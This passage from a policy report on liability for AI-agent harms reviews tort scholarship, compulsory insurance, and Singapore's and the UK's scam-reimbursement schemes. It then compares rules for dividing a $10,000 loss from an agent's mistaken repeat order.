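In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues for going beyond existing law by treating training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Negligence mainly depends on whether a developer skipped a known precaution, and the most important precautions for advanced AI may not exist yet. Strict liability would give developers a reason to invent them, or to delay a risky release. This argument is stronger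 for disasters than for a mistaken fruit order, where the useful precautions are obvious and mostly up to other companies.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, puts more responsibility on the people who use AI. The article compares them to employers, who must pay for harm their employees do at work even if the employer was careful. Users choose the task and get the benefit, so they have good reason to supervise the AI. But a user with no assets has little to lose. Fining shell phone companies has the same weakness.

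In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A company then couldn't avoid liability by showing that nobody meant any harm. That matters for agents because much of the harm they do is unintended.

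Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would address the problem of operators who can't pay. Insurers could charge more for agents with broad permissions or poor logs. But they would need reliable data on how often agents cause losses, and some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

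### Singapore's ordered list of duties

Rules on payment fraud offer a way to pay victims without first finding the culprit. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began on 16 December 2024, covers phishing scams in which a victim enters account details on a fake website and the scammer then takes money from the account.

*Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, published by the telecom regulator IMDA, describes rules that consider the bank's responsibility first and the telecom company's second. Suppose a customer loses S$8,000. If her bank broke any of its duties, such as sending an alert for each outgoing transaction, it is expected to pay the whole amount. If the bank met its duties but her telecom company broke one, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, neither has to pay under the framework, though her bank may still offer a goodwill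 payment. Banks come first because they hold the money, while telecom companies play only a supporting role.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists three duties for telecom companies. For texts that display a sender's name, they must connect only to authorised message distributors and block messages from any others. They must also scan all texts for known malicious links.

After a public consultation, the regulators added a duty for banks to watch for phishing that rapidly drains an account. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (MAS and IMDA, 2024) gave banks another six months to comply. In some cases the bank must hold the money for at least 24 hours, and Gan admits these holds have already inconvenienced people making legitimate transfers.

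The framework is easy to apply partly because it covers little. According to A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud*, it excludes malware scams, payments the victim authorised, and cases where the victim gave away account details by phone or text. So the teacher would get nothing if she read her password to the caller posing as her bank. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of reported scams, and phishing accounted for only about 2% of the money lost.

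Victims can also lose cases that fall outside the framework's rules. In *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed*, Toh (2026) reports on a man who lost S$3,456 in a credit card scam. A tribunal said that sharing card details or a one-time password was not gross negligence, but ignoring repeated warnings was, so he bore the loss.

Phishing cases fell by 26.8% in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Scams of all kinds fell by 27.6%, so the figures show no clear effect of the framework on the number of phishing cases.

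Losses give more reason to think that banks' duty to watch for drained accounts, which took effect in June 2025, has helped. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that phishing losses fell 68%, from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, while losses from all scams fell 17.9%. The average phishing loss fell from about S$8,000 to S$3,100. The timing fits, but a few very large thefts in early 2025 could also explain the drop, and banks had been replacing one-time passwords sent by text with safer methods.

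### Mandatory reimbursement in the UK

The UK scheme is broader and doesn't depend on whether a bank did anything wrong. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse customers whom scammers tricked into sending money. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half.

If a British teacher sent £5,000 to the fake bank, her own bank could deduct up to £100 and would have to refund the rest. If it deducted the full £100, her bank and the bank that received the money would each pay £2,450. Refunds are mandatory only up to £85,000. The scheme doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, or customers who were not cautious enough.

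Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), studied the first year. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scam payments per month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Share of all such losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Annual value of scams | – | £73 million lower |
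| Firms' annual costs, apart from refunds | – | £44–56 million higher |

The value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023. It fell most at firms that had previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the new costs motivated them. Receiving banks had the clearest new incentive, because they had to pay half of each refund for money sent to their customers' accounts. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected fraud levels, although some people had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless.

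The PSR attributes the fall to the policy. Frontier Economics is more cautious, because the rules applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. This matters because the policy's savings cover firms' extra costs only if it caused at least 60% to 77% of the £73 million fall. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate of the benefits is conservative, since fraud would probably have grown without the policy. But some scammers may have switched to payments the scheme doesn't cover.

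Victims' chances of reimbursement also vary by firm. According to the PSR, firms reimbursed 97% of losses within the scheme's scope, but the share of all losses that individual firms reimbursed ranged from 21% to 94%. Differences in record-keeping explain some of this gap. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026.

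Both countries can pay victims without finding the scammer because they already know which companies to ask. A payment record shows which two banks were involved, and a customer knows her telecom company. The victim of an AI agent may not know which vendor or platform was involved, so a similar scheme would still need some tracing. The easiest place to start would be purchases on a payment network, where records already exist and a cap could keep claims affordable.

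### Dividing a $10,000 loss

Suppose a restaurant's agent orders $10,000 of fish by mistake because it keeps repeating the order when a confirmation is slow to arrive. The restaurant uses an agent platform, which rents a model from a vendor and buys through an ordering service. The fish spoils, the restaurant is insolvent, and the wholesaler loses $10,000.

A court divides the fault as follows:

- The restaurant is 40% at fault for turning off its spending limit.
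- The platform is 30% at fault for ignoring earlier reports of repeated orders.
- The ordering service is 20% at fault for accepting identical orders without checking them.
- The model vendor is 10% at fault because its model misread the delay as a failed order.

Under proportional fault, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can then ask the others to contribute. The table is based on the assumption that the companies divide the restaurant's share in proportion to their own fault. The ordered list follows Singapore's model, with the platform first, the ordering service second and the vendor third. Under strict vendor liability, the vendor pays regardless of what the others did.

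| Rule | Platform | Ordering service | Vendor | Wholesaler's loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional fault | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $5,000 | $3,333 | $1,667 | $0 |
| Ordered list, platform broke a duty | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordered list, everyone met their duties | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Strict vendor liability | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

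Proportional fault seems fair to the companies, but the wholesaler loses the insolvent restaurant's share. It also gives companies little reason to avoid customers who can't pay for the harm they cause. It requires the most evidence, because a court needs good logs from the whole chain to set the percentages. Arguing over the vendor's 10% could easily cost more than the $1,000 at stake.

Joint and several liability protects the wholesaler as long as one company can pay. Each company then has a reason to check that its partners are solvent or insured. But the wholesaler will probably sue the richest company. If the platform and ordering service also went bankrupt, the vendor would pay $10,000 even though it was only 10% at fault. Vendors might respond by refusing small customers.

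An ordered list makes claims cheaper, since the wholesaler only has to show which duty a company broke. Companies have a strong reason to meet the listed duties and keep proof that they did, but little reason to do more. Companies lower on the list can also benefit when one above them fails. In Singapore, a telecom company that failed to filter a scam text pays nothing if the bank also broke a duty.

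Strict vendor liability is the simplest rule for the wholesaler, if it can find the vendor. The vendor would have a reason to improve its model and drop reckless platforms, but would probably raise prices for everyone. The rule would also do nothing about self-hosted models and would give the other companies less reason to be careful.

The rules also affect whether anyone pays for a useful precaution. Suppose a check for repeated orders would cost the ordering service $5,000 a year and prevent two such losses, worth $20,000. Under proportional fault, the check would save the service only $4,000, so the service would have no financial reason to install it. Under joint and several liability, it would save the service $6,667, enough to justify the cost.

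Under an ordered list that makes this check a duty, the ordering service would save $20,000 if the platform had met its own duties and nothing if it hadn't. Under strict vendor liability, the ordering service would save nothing. The vendor would gain by paying for the check itself, but it may have no contract with the ordering service and may not know which service the agent uses.

A rule like the UK's could split the loss equally between the platform and the ordering service, whoever was at fault. The check would then save the ordering service $10,000 a year, whether or not the platform had done its part.
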